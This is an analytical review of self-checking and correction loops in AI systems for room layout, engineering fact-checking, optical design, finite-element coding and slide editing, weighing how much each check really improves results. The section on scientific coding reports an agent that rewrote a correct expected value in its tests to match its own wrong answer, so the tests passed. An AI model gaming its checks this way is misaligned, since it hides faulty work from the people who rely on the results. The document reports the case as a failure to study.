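By the benchmark's own measure, 12.37% of the original living room layouts in InStruct and 28.86% of the original bedroom layouts also contain at least one item that crosses a boundary. Both the generator and the evaluator were trained on these layouts, so the evaluator may have learned to accept some violations.

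### How much of the improvement came from correction

The main measure is the share of rooms in which at least one item crosses a boundary such as a wall. The two earlier systems in the comparison, DiffuScene and SemLayout, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a layout.

| System | Living rooms | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuScene | 92.90% | 95.14% |
| SemLayout | 91.69% | 88.90% |
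| Generator alone | 20.00% | 21.14% |
| One check after all items are placed | 20.50% | 17.74% |
| Check after each item, one revision | 16.85% | 7.14% |
| Check after each item, up to two revisions | 10.04% | 5.17% |
| Check after each item, up to four revisions | 8.43% | 4.74% |

Most of the gap between Agentic Designer and the earlier systems comes from its generator, not from correction. In living rooms, the generator alone is 72 percentage points better than SemLayout, and the default correction step adds 3 more. In bedrooms, the figures are 68 and 14. The 3-point gain in living rooms may be partly chance, because InStruct's stated split leaves roughly 980 living rooms for testing, and random variation in a sample that size could easily move each figure by a point or more. The 14-point gain in bedrooms is too large for that explanation.

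The comparison with the earlier systems is also uneven. Yang and colleagues used the trained versions that the systems' developers had released, without retraining them on InStruct. DiffuScene also receives only the outline of the room, without the doors and windows.

Unfamiliar rooms cannot be the whole explanation. On 3D-FRONT, which both earlier systems had originally used, they still broke the boundary rule in 76% to 94% of rooms, while Agentic Designer broke it in 14.81% of living rooms and 8.33% of bedrooms. But in the version of 3D-FRONT adapted for this test, the original layouts break the rule in 65% of living rooms and 73% of bedrooms. The earlier systems had learned from data full of this fault. Cleaner training data could therefore account for much of the new generator's advantage, and retraining one of the earlier systems on InStruct would have shown how much.

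### Errors that spread to later objects

The argument for checking each item immediately is that one misplaced item can lead to others. The generator chooses each position based on what is already in the room. If the sofa is halfway through a wall, a coffee table placed in front of it may end up in the wrong place too, and then so may the television stand.

The results for the generator alone fit this account. It averaged 0.38 misplaced items per living room, but only 20% of living rooms had any, so those rooms averaged nearly two each. If errors were independent, about 32% of rooms would have had at least one. However, awkwardly shaped rooms could also cause errors to cluster.

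Yang and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They ran the same generator twice, once building on its own uncorrected furniture placements and once on placements that had been checked and, if necessary, revised. In both cases they scored only the generator's first proposals, before any revision. The share of rooms with a violation was lower when the generator built on corrected placements, falling from 20.00% to 17.97% in living rooms and from 21.14% to 17.38% in bedrooms. Overlap between items fell by more than a third in both room types.

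So errors spread, but only modestly. In living rooms, better first proposals account for about two of the three points the full system gained. In bedrooms, they account for about four of the fourteen, and the rest comes from the refiner moving the faulty items themselves.

Checking everything once at the end loses the benefit of placing each item in a layout that has already been corrected. It did not reduce boundary violations in living rooms and reduced them by only 3.4 points in bedrooms. By then all the furniture is in place, and moving one item may require moving several. The late check did reduce overlap in living rooms more than the default system did, scoring 2.54 against 3.27 (lower is better).

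A second revision helped living rooms more than the first had, and it also halved their overlap score, from 3.27 to 1.63. This suggests the first revision often fixes one problem but creates another, for example by moving a cabinet out of a wall and into a chair. The first proposals made with a corrected history had an overlap score of 2.19, so the single unchecked revision may have made overlap worse. The comparison is not exact because these were separate runs of a system that samples its proposals at random.

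### Ratings by people and the cost in time

In one study, 31 participants rated layouts for 30 rooms from 1 to 5 on ease of movement, furniture placement and proportions. Agentic Designer scored between 4.74 and 4.80, while the earlier systems scored between 1.32 and 3.02. A separate study compared the generator alone with the full system.

| Mean rating | Generator alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
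| Ease of movement | 3.63 | 4.44 |
| Placement | 3.15 | 4.39 |
| Proportions | 3.70 | 4.49 |

These gains are hard to explain given how rarely the refiner revises a layout. At the default setting, it made 0.04 revisions per item in living rooms and 0.07 in bedrooms, or roughly one revision for every two living rooms and one for every three bedrooms. At least 40% of living rooms and 60% of bedrooms therefore had no revisions. The revised rooms would have had to improve by much more than 0.8 to 1.2 points to raise the average over all rooms by that amount. The gain would be easier to explain if the raters mainly saw rooms with visible faults, or if the two sets of layouts differed by chance.

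A single pass took 9.87 seconds for a living room and 3.86 seconds for a bedroom. The full system took 23.97 and 8.62 seconds, or 2.2 to 2.4 times as long, though few people would mind the wait when furnishing one room.

### Why use a learned checker?

The benchmark calculates overlaps and boundary violations exactly when scoring results, and labelling the disturbed training items required knowing which rules each one broke. It is therefore odd to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to estimate the same answers.

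There are reasons to add a model's judgement to a calculation, but they don't justify replacing the calculation. Orientation is partly a matter of judgement, since a chair may face a desk, a window or a conversation. A learned checker might also allow sensible exceptions, such as a chair tucked under a table, which a crude overlap test would reject.

Replacing it has a drawback that appears when the refiner gets more attempts. In bedrooms, the average number of revisions was 0.10 per item with a limit of either three or four attempts. Yang and colleagues take this levelling off as evidence that the refiner fixes faults quickly, but revisions also stop when the evaluator passes a faulty item. With a limit of three, 0.12 items per bedroom still crossed a boundary. If the evaluator had been rejecting all of them, a fourth attempt would have added about 0.025 revisions per item. The actual increase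 was less than 0.01, so the evaluator had probably passed more than half of these items.

The system also fails on rooms with deep recesses in their outside walls. A recess looks like a nook on the plan, and the model sometimes puts furniture there even though the space is outdoors. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's reasoning from coordinates written as text, and propose adding a vision-language model or another component that can interpret the room's shape. A standard geometric test would also show whether a point lies inside the room's outline.

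In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared model judgement with calculation on requests that are harder to turn into rules, such as a shared student room with one messy occupant and one neat one. They had GPT-5.4 write 50 small checking programs for each request, using ready-made functions for distance, direction and overlap. The programs voted on each layout. A person labelled about ten examples per request, and these labels helped the model write the programs and helped set the weight of each program's vote.

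The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a checker accepts most of the good layouts and few of the bad ones. On 3D rooms, groups of language models acting as judges scored between 0.11 and 0.49, depending on how their votes were combined. The programs scored between 0.77 and 0.84. The judges were general-purpose models, so an evaluator trained for the task might do better.

Zhang and colleagues also put the checkers into a correction loop with up to ten attempts. A person then judged 25 finished rooms for each of five requests.

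| Checker | Rooms that passed | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 1 |
| Vision-language model with comments | 40.8% | 2.87 |
| Programs, pass or fail only | 65.6% | 6.37 |
| Programs with reasons | 89.6% | 2.21 |

Much of the improvement came from rejecting bad rooms accurately and trying again. Giving reasons for each rejection added 24 points and cut the number of attempts by about two-thirds, which suggests that Agentic Designer's refiner would also work better if it received details of which wall an item crosses and by how far. On one request, using the vision-language model as the checker did slightly worse than using no checker (12% against 14%), because the model accepted many rooms that the person rejected.

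A program can repair a layout as well as check it. In *HDSL* (2026), a language model drafts the layout, and a program then adjusts it using calculated forces. One force pulls each item towards the permitted part of the room, and another pushes overlapping items apart, more strongly the more they overlap.

### Letting a solver place the furniture

The alternative is to stop asking the language model for coordinates. *Co-Layout* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model only to turn a client's request into a list of rooms, furniture sizes and constraints, such as a kitchen next to the dining room or a chair facing a desk. An optimizer, a program that searches for the best arrangement under fixed rules, then decides where everything goes. *Co-Layout* plans a whole floor, including the rooms, so its task is broader than furnishing a given room.

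The method divides the floor into a grid of cells and describes each cell with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Let *p* be 1 if a cell belongs to a corridor, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be 1 if it belongs to room 1 to room *n*. Every indoor cell must satisfy

*p* + *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ = 1

so it belongs to exactly one room or to a corridor. Each piece of furniture has its own variable *f* for each cell. In every cell, *f* cannot exceed the *x* of the room that the furniture belongs to, which keeps a bed inside its bedroom. The *f* values of all the furniture in a room cannot add up to more than 1 in any cell, which rules out overlap. Faults that Agentic Designer tries to find and repair cannot occur in a valid solution here.

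Access is harder to express because it depends on the whole floor. Xiang and colleagues treat it like water that enters at the front door and flows through the corridor, which includes rooms without walls, such as an open living room. The entrance supplies one unit of water for each corridor cell, and each cell uses one unit. Water can flow only between corridor cells, so if part of the corridor were cut off, its cells would get none and the layout would break the rules. Each room must also have a furniture-free cell next to the corridor. Other goals, such as a room's target area, are preferences that the optimizer can sacrifice for a penalty.

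Without these rules, furniture blocked room entrances and some corridors broke into separate pieces. Planning the rooms first and then the furniture caused similar problems, because the second step no longer considered access. These comparisons rely on example floor plans rather than counts over a large test set.

The main results come from only five floor plans. Co-Layout's layouts had no overlapping furniture and nothing outside the boundary, but its rules guarantee both, so this mainly confirms that the program works. AnyHome, an earlier system without this optimizer, also had no overlap and scored 0.04 for items outside the boundary.

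Human ratings are more informative. In 64 valid responses, Co-Layout scored higher than Holodeck, another earlier system, for matching the request (3.77 vs. 3.43 out of 5), sensible layout (3.23 vs. 3.12) and clear paths (3.41 vs. 3.06). The small difference in sensible layout suggests that perfect geometry is only a small part of what people want from a floor plan.

The program also simplifies the problem by rounding furniture to whole grid cells and letting each piece face only one of four directions. It handles furniture that stands on the floor, but not shelves on a wall or lamps on a table. It adds doors and windows after the optimization and chooses each door's position at random from suitable stretches of wall that no furniture blocks, whereas the doors in a client's existing flat cannot move.

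The remaining weakness is the language model's list of constraints, which may be impossible to satisfy in full, for example if it includes more furniture than the floor can hold. Xiang and colleagues report that conflicting constraints make the solutions worse, and suggest repeated refinement or human feedback as a remedy.

*Co-DSL* (2026) describes a system that makes this kind of correction. A language model wrote a program for a round tea table with four place settings, but the solver could not find an error-free arrangement in the time allowed. It returned a list of failures, including a spoon that overlapped a placemat. The model changed some lines of its program, and the solver then produced a layout. In this correction loop, the model corrects the requirements and leaves the coordinates to the solver.

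Solvers can also handle rooms that aren't rectangular. In *PolyLayout* (2026), a vision-language model generates an arrangement and a solver fits it to the outline of the floor, including L, T and U shapes. In tests with IKEA furniture in real rooms, it kept every item within bounds. The geometric results all come from eleven rooms, five of them not rectangular. No earlier system could handle those five, so the results for them have no comparison.

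### Separate checks for the plan and the positions

In *WorldEdge* (November 2026), Shan, Yang and colleagues present a system that furnishes rooms for simulated robots. It uses a model's judgement and calculation at different stages. A typical task is to put a vase on a bedroom nightstand, so the room must contain both and leave the robot space to reach them.

GPT-6.1-sol, a language model from OpenAI, first lists the furniture without sizes or positions. The same model then acts as a critic and scores the list from 0 to 10 on six aspects, including realism, completeness and space for the robot. A program accepts the list if every score is at least 7 and the critic found no major problem. Otherwise, a reviser gets one attempt to improve it. The system keeps the revision only if the total of the six scores does not fall.

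In one bedroom, every item stood on the floor, and the critic scored its completeness at only 6. The reviser replaced a floor lamp with a table lamp on the nightstand. The total score rose from 56 to the maximum of 60, so the system kept the change.

Few revisions satisfied the critic in a test on 150 single-room designs. The critic accepted 29 designs at the first review and sent 121 for revision. The system kept 74 of the revised versions and went back to the original for the other 47. Only 6 of the 74 met the critic's standard, so 115 of the 150 designs went on to the next stage with unresolved objections. On a second set of 460 simpler tasks, the critic accepted 253 designs at the first review, and the system undid 59 of the 207 revisions.

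The rule only prevents the critic's own total from falling. Shan and colleagues did not have an outside judge compare the original designs with the revised ones, so the value of the 74 kept revisions is unknown.

Positions come later and are checked differently. A trained model sets the size of each item, and GPT-6.1-sol drafts two layouts. A program checks each draft for collisions, boundary violations, blocked doors and whether the robot can access the objects it needs. The program chooses the draft with fewer violations, then searches for new positions for the items at fault. It accepts a new layout only if that layout ranks better than the old one.

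As with Agentic Designer, most of the advantage in collisions was there before any correction. With a single draft and no repair, 0.53% of objects collided and 3.33% of 150 scenes contained a collision, compared with 3.82% and 18.67% for the best earlier method.

The checks made a bigger difference on the full set of rules, which includes access. The share of scenes without any violation was 78.0% for one draft, 88.0% for the better of two, and 95.3% after the repair search. More than half of the total gain came from choosing between drafts, which involves no revision. The same program guided the search and measured the result, so some improvement was inevitable.

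GPT-6.1-sol then reviewed the layouts for problems that the program could not calculate, such as two chairs on the wrong sides of a table. It attempted 228 corrections. The program rejected 98 because they worsened its measurements of the layout, and another 28 contained no usable proposal. For the rest, the model compared the old and new layouts twice, with the order reversed the second time, without being told which was which. A correction passed only if the model chose the new layout both times, and 80 did.

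Checking objects one at a time makes the system slow. A layout takes 479 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model, and a complete room takes about 39 minutes.

The layout check also treats every item as a solid box, so a corner sofa fills the empty space inside its corner and an open shelf has no openings. When Shan and colleagues replaced the boxes with detailed shapes, only 30.7% of the 150 finished rooms passed every physical check. Collisions were rare, but just 51 rooms passed the test that each object rests properly on its intended support. A last round of repairs had raised the pass rate from 28.0% to 30.7% but lowered the score for having the required objects in their starting places from 86.7% to 85.0%. The main results combine the higher pass rate from after the repairs with the higher object score from before them.

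## Checking invented facts and calculations in engineering advice

Software can measure a bracket or a room, but measurements won't show whether an alloy is as strong as a design assistant claims, or whether a part complies with a standard. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, counts fabricated equations and parameters separately from broken constraints. A checker can test the assistant's claims against the model's memory, a document or database, or a new calculation.

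### Chain-of-verification

Chain-of-verification uses only the model's memory. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a request for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts an answer, which wrongly includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as where Clinton was born.
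3. It answers the questions separately, without seeing the draft, and gives Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the list to agree with these answers.

The third step hides the draft from the model because models tend to repeat mistakes in the text they are given. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, since a model tends to agree with whatever claim the question contains. A design assistant should therefore ask itself "What is the strength of this alloy?" rather than "Is the strength of this alloy 350 megapascals?"

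In tests with Llama 65B, an open model of the time, only about 17% of the names in its lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, so it could often give the right answer to a question about something it had gotten wrong in a list. The best version of the method raised the share of correct names to 36%, mostly by deleting names. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, and correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Deletion works for a list of politicians, but an engineer who needs an alloy's strength can't use an answer that omits it.

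The method cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Models are also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they produced it themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study using questions about medical images, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own wrong answers.

Newer models gained little from chain-of-verification on facts about materials. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Among answers that gave a value, the share of wrong chemical formulas fell from 21.7% to 18.8%. The error rate for formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, fell from 31.3% to 29.5%, while the rate for crystal symmetry rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. Each answer took four calls to the model instead of one.

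### CoVe-RAG+ and its disputed numbers

Joseph describes CoVe-RAG+, a system that keeps the checking questions but answers them from retrieved documents. It searches by meaning and keyword, and ranks authoritative and recent sources higher. The user receives the answer with a report that gives the evidence and a confidence score for each claim.

Joseph tested it on a 45,000-entry engineering subset of the public database Wikidata and on an engineering version of MultiSpanQA, a set of questions that each have several answers. Joseph does not state how many questions the models answered. The two baselines were chain-of-verification from memory and retrieval without checking.

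| System | Precision | Recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| CoVe-RAG+ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

Precision is the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall is the share of expected facts that the answer includes. FActScore is an automatic measure in which a language model checks the statements in a text against retrieved passages.

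A serious problem with these results is that all three FActScores are identical to scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023 for a different experiment, in which Llama 65B wrote short biographies without retrieved documents. In that experiment, 55.9 was the score with no checking, and 60.8 and 71.4 were the scores for two versions of chain-of-verification. The six precision and recall figures also appear in the 2023 tables. In both papers, 0.36 is the precision of chain-of-verification, but the other five figures belong to different methods or measures in the 2023 paper. Both papers report an improvement of 28%.

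Joseph does not explain the match. Two-digit figures can easily coincide, but three scores identical to those from a different task are very unlikely to be chance. Unless Joseph can explain the match or somebody repeats the experiment, the table should not count as evidence that retrieval improves self-checking.

The human ratings do not have this problem. Five mechanical engineers, each with more than ten years of experience, rated 100 answers. CoVe-RAG+ scored 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 4.4 for compliance with standards, compared with 3.8 and 3.5 for chain-of-verification from memory. The engineers did not rate retrieval alone, so we cannot tell from their scores whether the checking questions improved the answers beyond what the retrieved documents did.

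### Correcting facts from a database

Polat and colleagues provide better evidence that outside sources help. In their main system, an ordinary program extracts formulas and properties from a model's answer and compares them with databases such as PubChem, a public collection of chemical data. If a value differs, the model receives the database value and answers again. This cut the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%.

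The program flagged 82% of the wrong formulas, and the models repaired 97% of those. That should cut the error rate from 22% to 22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, which is close to the measured figure. The error rate for formation energies fell only from 31% to 24%, because the program flagged just 19% of the wrong ones. The difficulty was finding the errors, since the models repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors across the three kinds of fact.

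Polat and colleagues also flagged formation energies when eight answers from the same model disagreed. Detection rose to about 94% where the program could read the values, but the error rate did not fall, because the flags did not include the right value and the model often replaced one wrong value with another.

The benefit also depended on the generator. Qwen3-235B's formula errors fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5 had only 1% to begin with.

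Databases can cause false rejections too. The program flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how a semiconductor conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database values came from a computational method that underestimates band gaps by 1 to 2 electronvolts, so a correction agent that trusted the database would have replaced correct values with wrong ones.

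Finding the right record can also be difficult. A live search by name found all 141 molecules in the test but only 27 of 127 crystals, and seven of those 27 records gave the wrong symmetry. For rutile, one crystal form of titanium dioxide, the search returned the symmetry of another form with the same formula. Similar mistakes can happen with alloys, because an alloy's strength can vary greatly with heat treatment.

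### Recommending tools from an approved list

Software recommendations are easier to check, since a program only has to look up a name. In *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026) studied Online-CADCOM, a website that helps engineers choose tools for work such as circuit-board design. They sent 6,912 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted any recommended tool outside the site's inventory of 82 verified tools as a hallucination.

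They tried three restrictions. The first gave the model database records of relevant tools. The second listed all 82 tool names and told the model to recommend only those. The third required an answer in a fixed form with a field for the tool's name. The table shows the average share of recommended tools outside the inventory, for three models available in January 2026 and three from February.

| Restrictions | January models | February models |
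|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Tool records | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| List of names | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Fixed form | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records and list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the list of names. The fixed form alone made the results worse, and Menxhiqi and Marinova suspect that a required field pushes the model to fill it. Part of the increase may come from the measurement, because their program finds names in form fields more reliably than in ordinary text. In a check of 50 answers, 27 of the 28 names it missed were in ordinary text. It also counted some filler in the forms, such as "Practical Tips", as tool names.

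Very few of these "hallucinations" were inventions. Menxhiqi looked up the 197 most frequent names outside the inventory and found no made-up products. Real products, such as Altium Designer and LTspice, accounted for 59.3% of the mentions of these 197 names. Another 22.6% were near misses for tools in the inventory, and 18.0% were generic phrases. The 197 names covered about three-quarters of all mentions of names outside the inventory. Invented names could be more common among the rest, since a model is less likely to invent the same name repeatedly.

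Without the list, the models had no information about which 82 tools the website had approved, so the fall from about two-thirds to 7% mostly measures the effect of providing the list.

In one case, GPT-5.2 first recommended Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro, all real products. With every restriction in place, it recommended KiCad, PCB Calculator and Impedance Calculator. Its hallucination rate fell from 100% to zero, but the study did not test which set suited the job better. The restriction still makes sense for a company that supports only certain software.

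Even with all three restrictions, about half the answers contained at least one name from outside the inventory, and 17.5% contained a real outside product. The system has no correction loop, so it never compares a finished answer with the inventory. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest adding this check, which would take little computation because it only looks up names.

### Testing an optical design by calculation

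Correct facts do not guarantee a correct calculation. Polat and colleagues gave their four models 52 tasks, such as working out a compound's molar mass from its formula. The models got 83% right on their own and 80% when the system corrected only the facts, a difference that could be due to chance. When a program also recalculated the final answer, the score rose to 90%. Nearly all of that gain came from Qwen3-235B.

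*Agentic metasurface design with self-correcting language-model systems* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaDesigner, which applies this kind of check to much longer calculations. It designs metasurfaces, flat sheets with tiny pillars that shape the light passing through them. One agent, the Solver, plans the work and uses simulation and optimization tools. Another, the Verifier, inspects the Solver's reasoning, code, results and reports, and can run the tools again to test a claim. The Solver assesses each objection before accepting it. Both agents use the same model, DeepSeek-V3.

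One task was to design a full-colour hologram with parts of the picture at six distances from the metasurface, between 51 and 56 micrometres. The metasurface had 512 by 512 elements and had to work with red, green and blue light. The Solver first turned a picture with depth information into target images for each colour. It put the colour channels in the order green, blue, red, but the simulation used the order red, green, blue. This assigned the green part of the picture to red light, the blue part to green light, and the red part to blue light.

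The simulated hologram still matched its target closely, with an average structural similarity of 0.9633, where 1 means identical. The comparison probably used the same target with its colours in the wrong order, in which case the swap would not have lowered the score.

The Verifier found the mistake by checking the code and how the Solver had prepared the data. Running the same simulation again would have produced another high score, because the fault was in its input data. The Solver corrected the order, and the similarity score rose to 0.9705. The whole job took 136 steps, 47 minutes and 5.62 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

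The Verifier also caught errors in two other tasks, designing a lens and an optical system that changes the style of a picture. For example, one report listed a neural network as having about 1.4 million parameters when it had 398,000. Several errors were only in the written reports and would not have affected the devices.

Wu and colleagues show that a checker can find real mistakes in a long technical calculation, but three demonstrations are too few to show how reliably. Their main results don't compare the system with and without the Verifier or count the errors it missed. No outside judge scored the designs, and nobody built the devices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that future versions need to use experimental feedback and account for what a factory can make.

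### When the test repeats the mistake

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined how these checks fail. They gave agents 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which predicts how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could run, test and revise their code. The researchers then studied 249 submissions that were still wrong.

In 73.1% of these cases, the agent had tested too few conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 28.5% of them, the test and the code shared an error or an unchecked assumption. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results, so its tests passed. In another task, it replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong answer.

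Using separate models to write the code and the tests seemed to help. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description without seeing the code. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote code in a single pass without being able to run it. Some of the gain could come from running and revising the code, which raised Claude Opus 5 from 65.9% to 77.1% without a separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues did not test Astra or Fable alone with the ability to run and revise their code.

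*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) points out that using a second model does not by itself make a check independent. Two models can misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

### Checking a design against the wrong requirement

Some systems combine documents with simulation. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for beams, trusses and frames. A finite element program calculates how far a beam bends, and another program compares the result with a limit, such as 1/250 of the span for a simple beam. If the beam bends too far, the system gives the model the excess and suggests changes, such as making the beam deeper. The model has up to ten rounds to fix the design. The system also retrieves the relevant clause of the Chinese building code.

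Compliance rose from 56.8% to 98.6% across 44 cases. The loop continues until the design passes its checks or no rounds remain, so a large rise is unsurprising if the same checks also measured compliance.

Checking the building code can expose a false claim about how much bending it permits, and running the simulation can expose a false claim that the beam stays within that limit. Neither check would reveal that the model had confused the span with the total length of the structure, and the simulation would then correctly analyse the wrong beam. Luo and colleagues therefore have the system draw the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and wait for the user to confirm the drawing before it starts the analysis.

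That drawing can expose a misread request, but the request itself may be wrong. If a client specifies pedestrian loads for a bridge that will also carry lorries, the drawing will match the request and the design can pass every check.

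## Judging slide edits against the user's instruction

Many different edits would satisfy a request to make a slide deck match its first slide. Nobody can calculate a single right answer, so the edits can only be judged against the instruction. An edit can do what the user asked and still spoil the slide, for example by pushing a text box over a chart or restyling something the user never mentioned.

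### Why adding one card can break a slide

A PowerPoint file stores a slide largely as a flat list of shapes, each with its own absolute position. The format uses 914,400 units to the inch, so a shape with a horizontal position of 3,390,900 starts about 3.7 inches from the slide's left edge. A flat list doesn't record that five cards form a row.

Suppose five cards, each 330 pixels wide, fill a row 1,730 pixels wide, with 20-pixel gaps between them. If the user asks for seven cards, each must shrink to 230 pixels, and the left edge of the fifth card moves from 1,400 to 1,000. If every card consists of a rectangle, an icon and a text box, the model must recalculate the positions of 15 existing shapes and add six new ones. An arithmetic mistake can make a heading overlap its neighbour.

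*ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) presents an editor that avoids most of this arithmetic. It uses the nested format of Figma Slides, a presentation program for designers. Each slide is a tree, in which a row contains cards and each card contains its own text and pictures. Positions are relative to the container, so moving a card moves everything inside it. A container can also have automatic layout, which spaces its contents by rule. In one test task, Case 112, the instruction is to expand a row of five cards to seven, with suitable content in the new ones. The model inserts two cards, and the software rearranges the row. The result scored 5 out of 5 for following the instruction and 4 for visual quality.

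The contrast with PowerPoint is slightly overstated, since PowerPoint files can contain groups of shapes. But the layout of an ordinary group does not adjust to fit a new shape.

Long files cause a different kind of error. PPTPilot, an editing agent introduced in *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025), either writes a Python script or rewrites the slide's XML directly. In *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) found that PPTPilot cuts any slide with more than 30,000 characters of XML down to the first and last 15,000. Of the 582 slides in their test decks, 132 were longer than that. With the model GPT-6 Sol, direct XML editing completed only 4 of the 34 tasks that involved such slides. In a run with a smaller model, it reduced a slide from 159 shapes to one.

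ACE shortens the input by choosing which parts of the deck the model receives. To edit particular slides, the model gets those slides in full; to translate the whole deck, it gets mainly the text and an identifier for each item. This cut the input by about 89% on average and seems to have helped accuracy too. On 16 tasks involving several slides, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the entire deck lowered its average instruction score by 0.75 points. Doing the same lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.38 points and made no difference to Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

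### Scoring an edit without a model answer

A common way to score an edit is to compare it with a finished deck prepared by a person. Ofengenden and colleagues do this in their benchmark of 100 PowerPoint decks. They also add a detailed rubric for each task. GPT-5 drafts the rubric from the original and finished decks, and a person checks it. The rubric for a presentation on the rock cycle, for example, requires a geology photo in a certain place and a labelled diagram in the centre of the third slide.

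On a tenth of the benchmark, the model judges' scores correlated with those of 25 human experts at 0.72 for following instructions and 0.81 for visual quality, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But a good edit can lose points for differing from the prepared reference. In an example from Jang and colleagues, ACE and a rival system were asked for boards showing categories of ensemble, and both produced usable boards that looked nothing like the reference.

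ACE's judge compares the edited deck with the original to check whether the changes carry out the instruction. A program first matches items in the two decks by their identifiers and lists everything added, removed or changed. GPT-5.5 receives this list, the instruction and a summary of the original slides. The summary matters because an unchanged slide may already have been as the user wanted. The judge then gives a score and a one-sentence reason.

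| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every requested change is exactly right, with no extra edits |
| 4 | Every requested change is there, with at most a tiny inaccuracy |
| 3 | Most changes are there, but at least one is incomplete or wrong |
| 2 | Only some of the changes are there |
| 1 | The changes are mostly missing or wrong |
| 0 | The edit ignores or contradicts the instruction |

If the score is below 4, the judge's reason becomes the next instruction to the editing model, which continues from the current deck. The loop stops at a score of 4 or after three rounds, including the original edit, so a deck gets at most two corrections.

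A list of changes helps the judge notice when an edit was never made. When Ofengenden and colleagues withheld this kind of list from their own judges, PPTPilot's instruction score rose from 2.36 to 3.76. But ACE's judge receives pictures of the slides only if the edit changed something visual, such as a photo or a drawing, so it could miss text that overflows its box after a text-only edit.

### Case 54

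In Case 54, the user wanted slides 2 to 9 to follow the layout of slide 1, which had a cream background, a centred company header and horizontal rules. GPT-5.5 was both the editor and the judge.

In the first round, the editor gave the other slides the background, header and rules, and moved some content down to make room. The judge scored the result 3. Its feedback was that the slides did not fully follow the structure of slide 1, that old footers remained, and that some content no longer fitted.

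The editor received this critique as its next instruction. It removed the leftover footers and refitted the displaced content. The judge gave the new version a score of 4, and the loop stopped.

The final 4 still allows for a small inaccuracy, and the same model both made the corrections and approved them.

### Results on 53 tasks

Jang and colleagues adapted most of their tasks from PPTArena. Their main experiments used 53 tasks that also work in PowerPoint. The table gives average scores with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the editor and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The visual scores came from a separate prompt and were not used to decide when to stop the loop.

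| Version | Instruction | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Flat format, one pass | 3.40 | 3.13 |
| Nested format, one pass | 4.04 | 3.75 |
| Nested format with correction | 4.45 | 4.02 |

The nested format added 0.64 points to the instruction score, and correction added 0.41. The format also added 0.69 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Gemini, the other two editing models. No judge guided these single-pass versions, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the correction results.

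The judge accepted 35 of the 53 decks after one pass. Of the 18 that went on to revision, 13 improved, 2 stayed the same and 3 got worse, each by no more than a point. The average score of these 18 rose by 0.94 points, from about 3 to about 4.

Of the 0.41-point gain in the average score over 53 tasks, 0.32 comes from the 18 tasks whose decks were changed, which gained 0.94 on average. The other 0.09 comes from the 35 unchanged decks, which GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 points higher on average the second time. A separate calculation from the loop's records gives a final score of 4.38, a gain of 0.34. The benefit of correction is therefore probably closer to a third of a point than to 0.41, or about half the benefit of the format.

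Correction helped a stronger editor less. GPT-5.5 scored 4.60 in a single pass and 4.74 with the loop. That gain of 0.14 is no larger than the change when identical decks were re-scored. GPT-5.5 was also judging its own edits, which could have inflated both scores. Still, the small gain fits the pattern in the first section, where a correction agent helped less as the generator improved.

In Ofengenden and colleagues' tests, a loop of up to three rounds of checking and revision also raised PPTPilot's instruction score, from 2.36 to 2.84. The choice of editing method made a bigger difference. Without the loop, PPTPilot scored 0.95 when restricted to XML and 2.06 when restricted to Python scripts.

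### Comparison with a rival on 94 tasks

The comparison with a rival system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a separate result because several things differ at once. Claude Code was given instructions for editing slides as a web page. It used the same Claude model as ACE and could also inspect and revise its work, but ACE's judge did not guide it.

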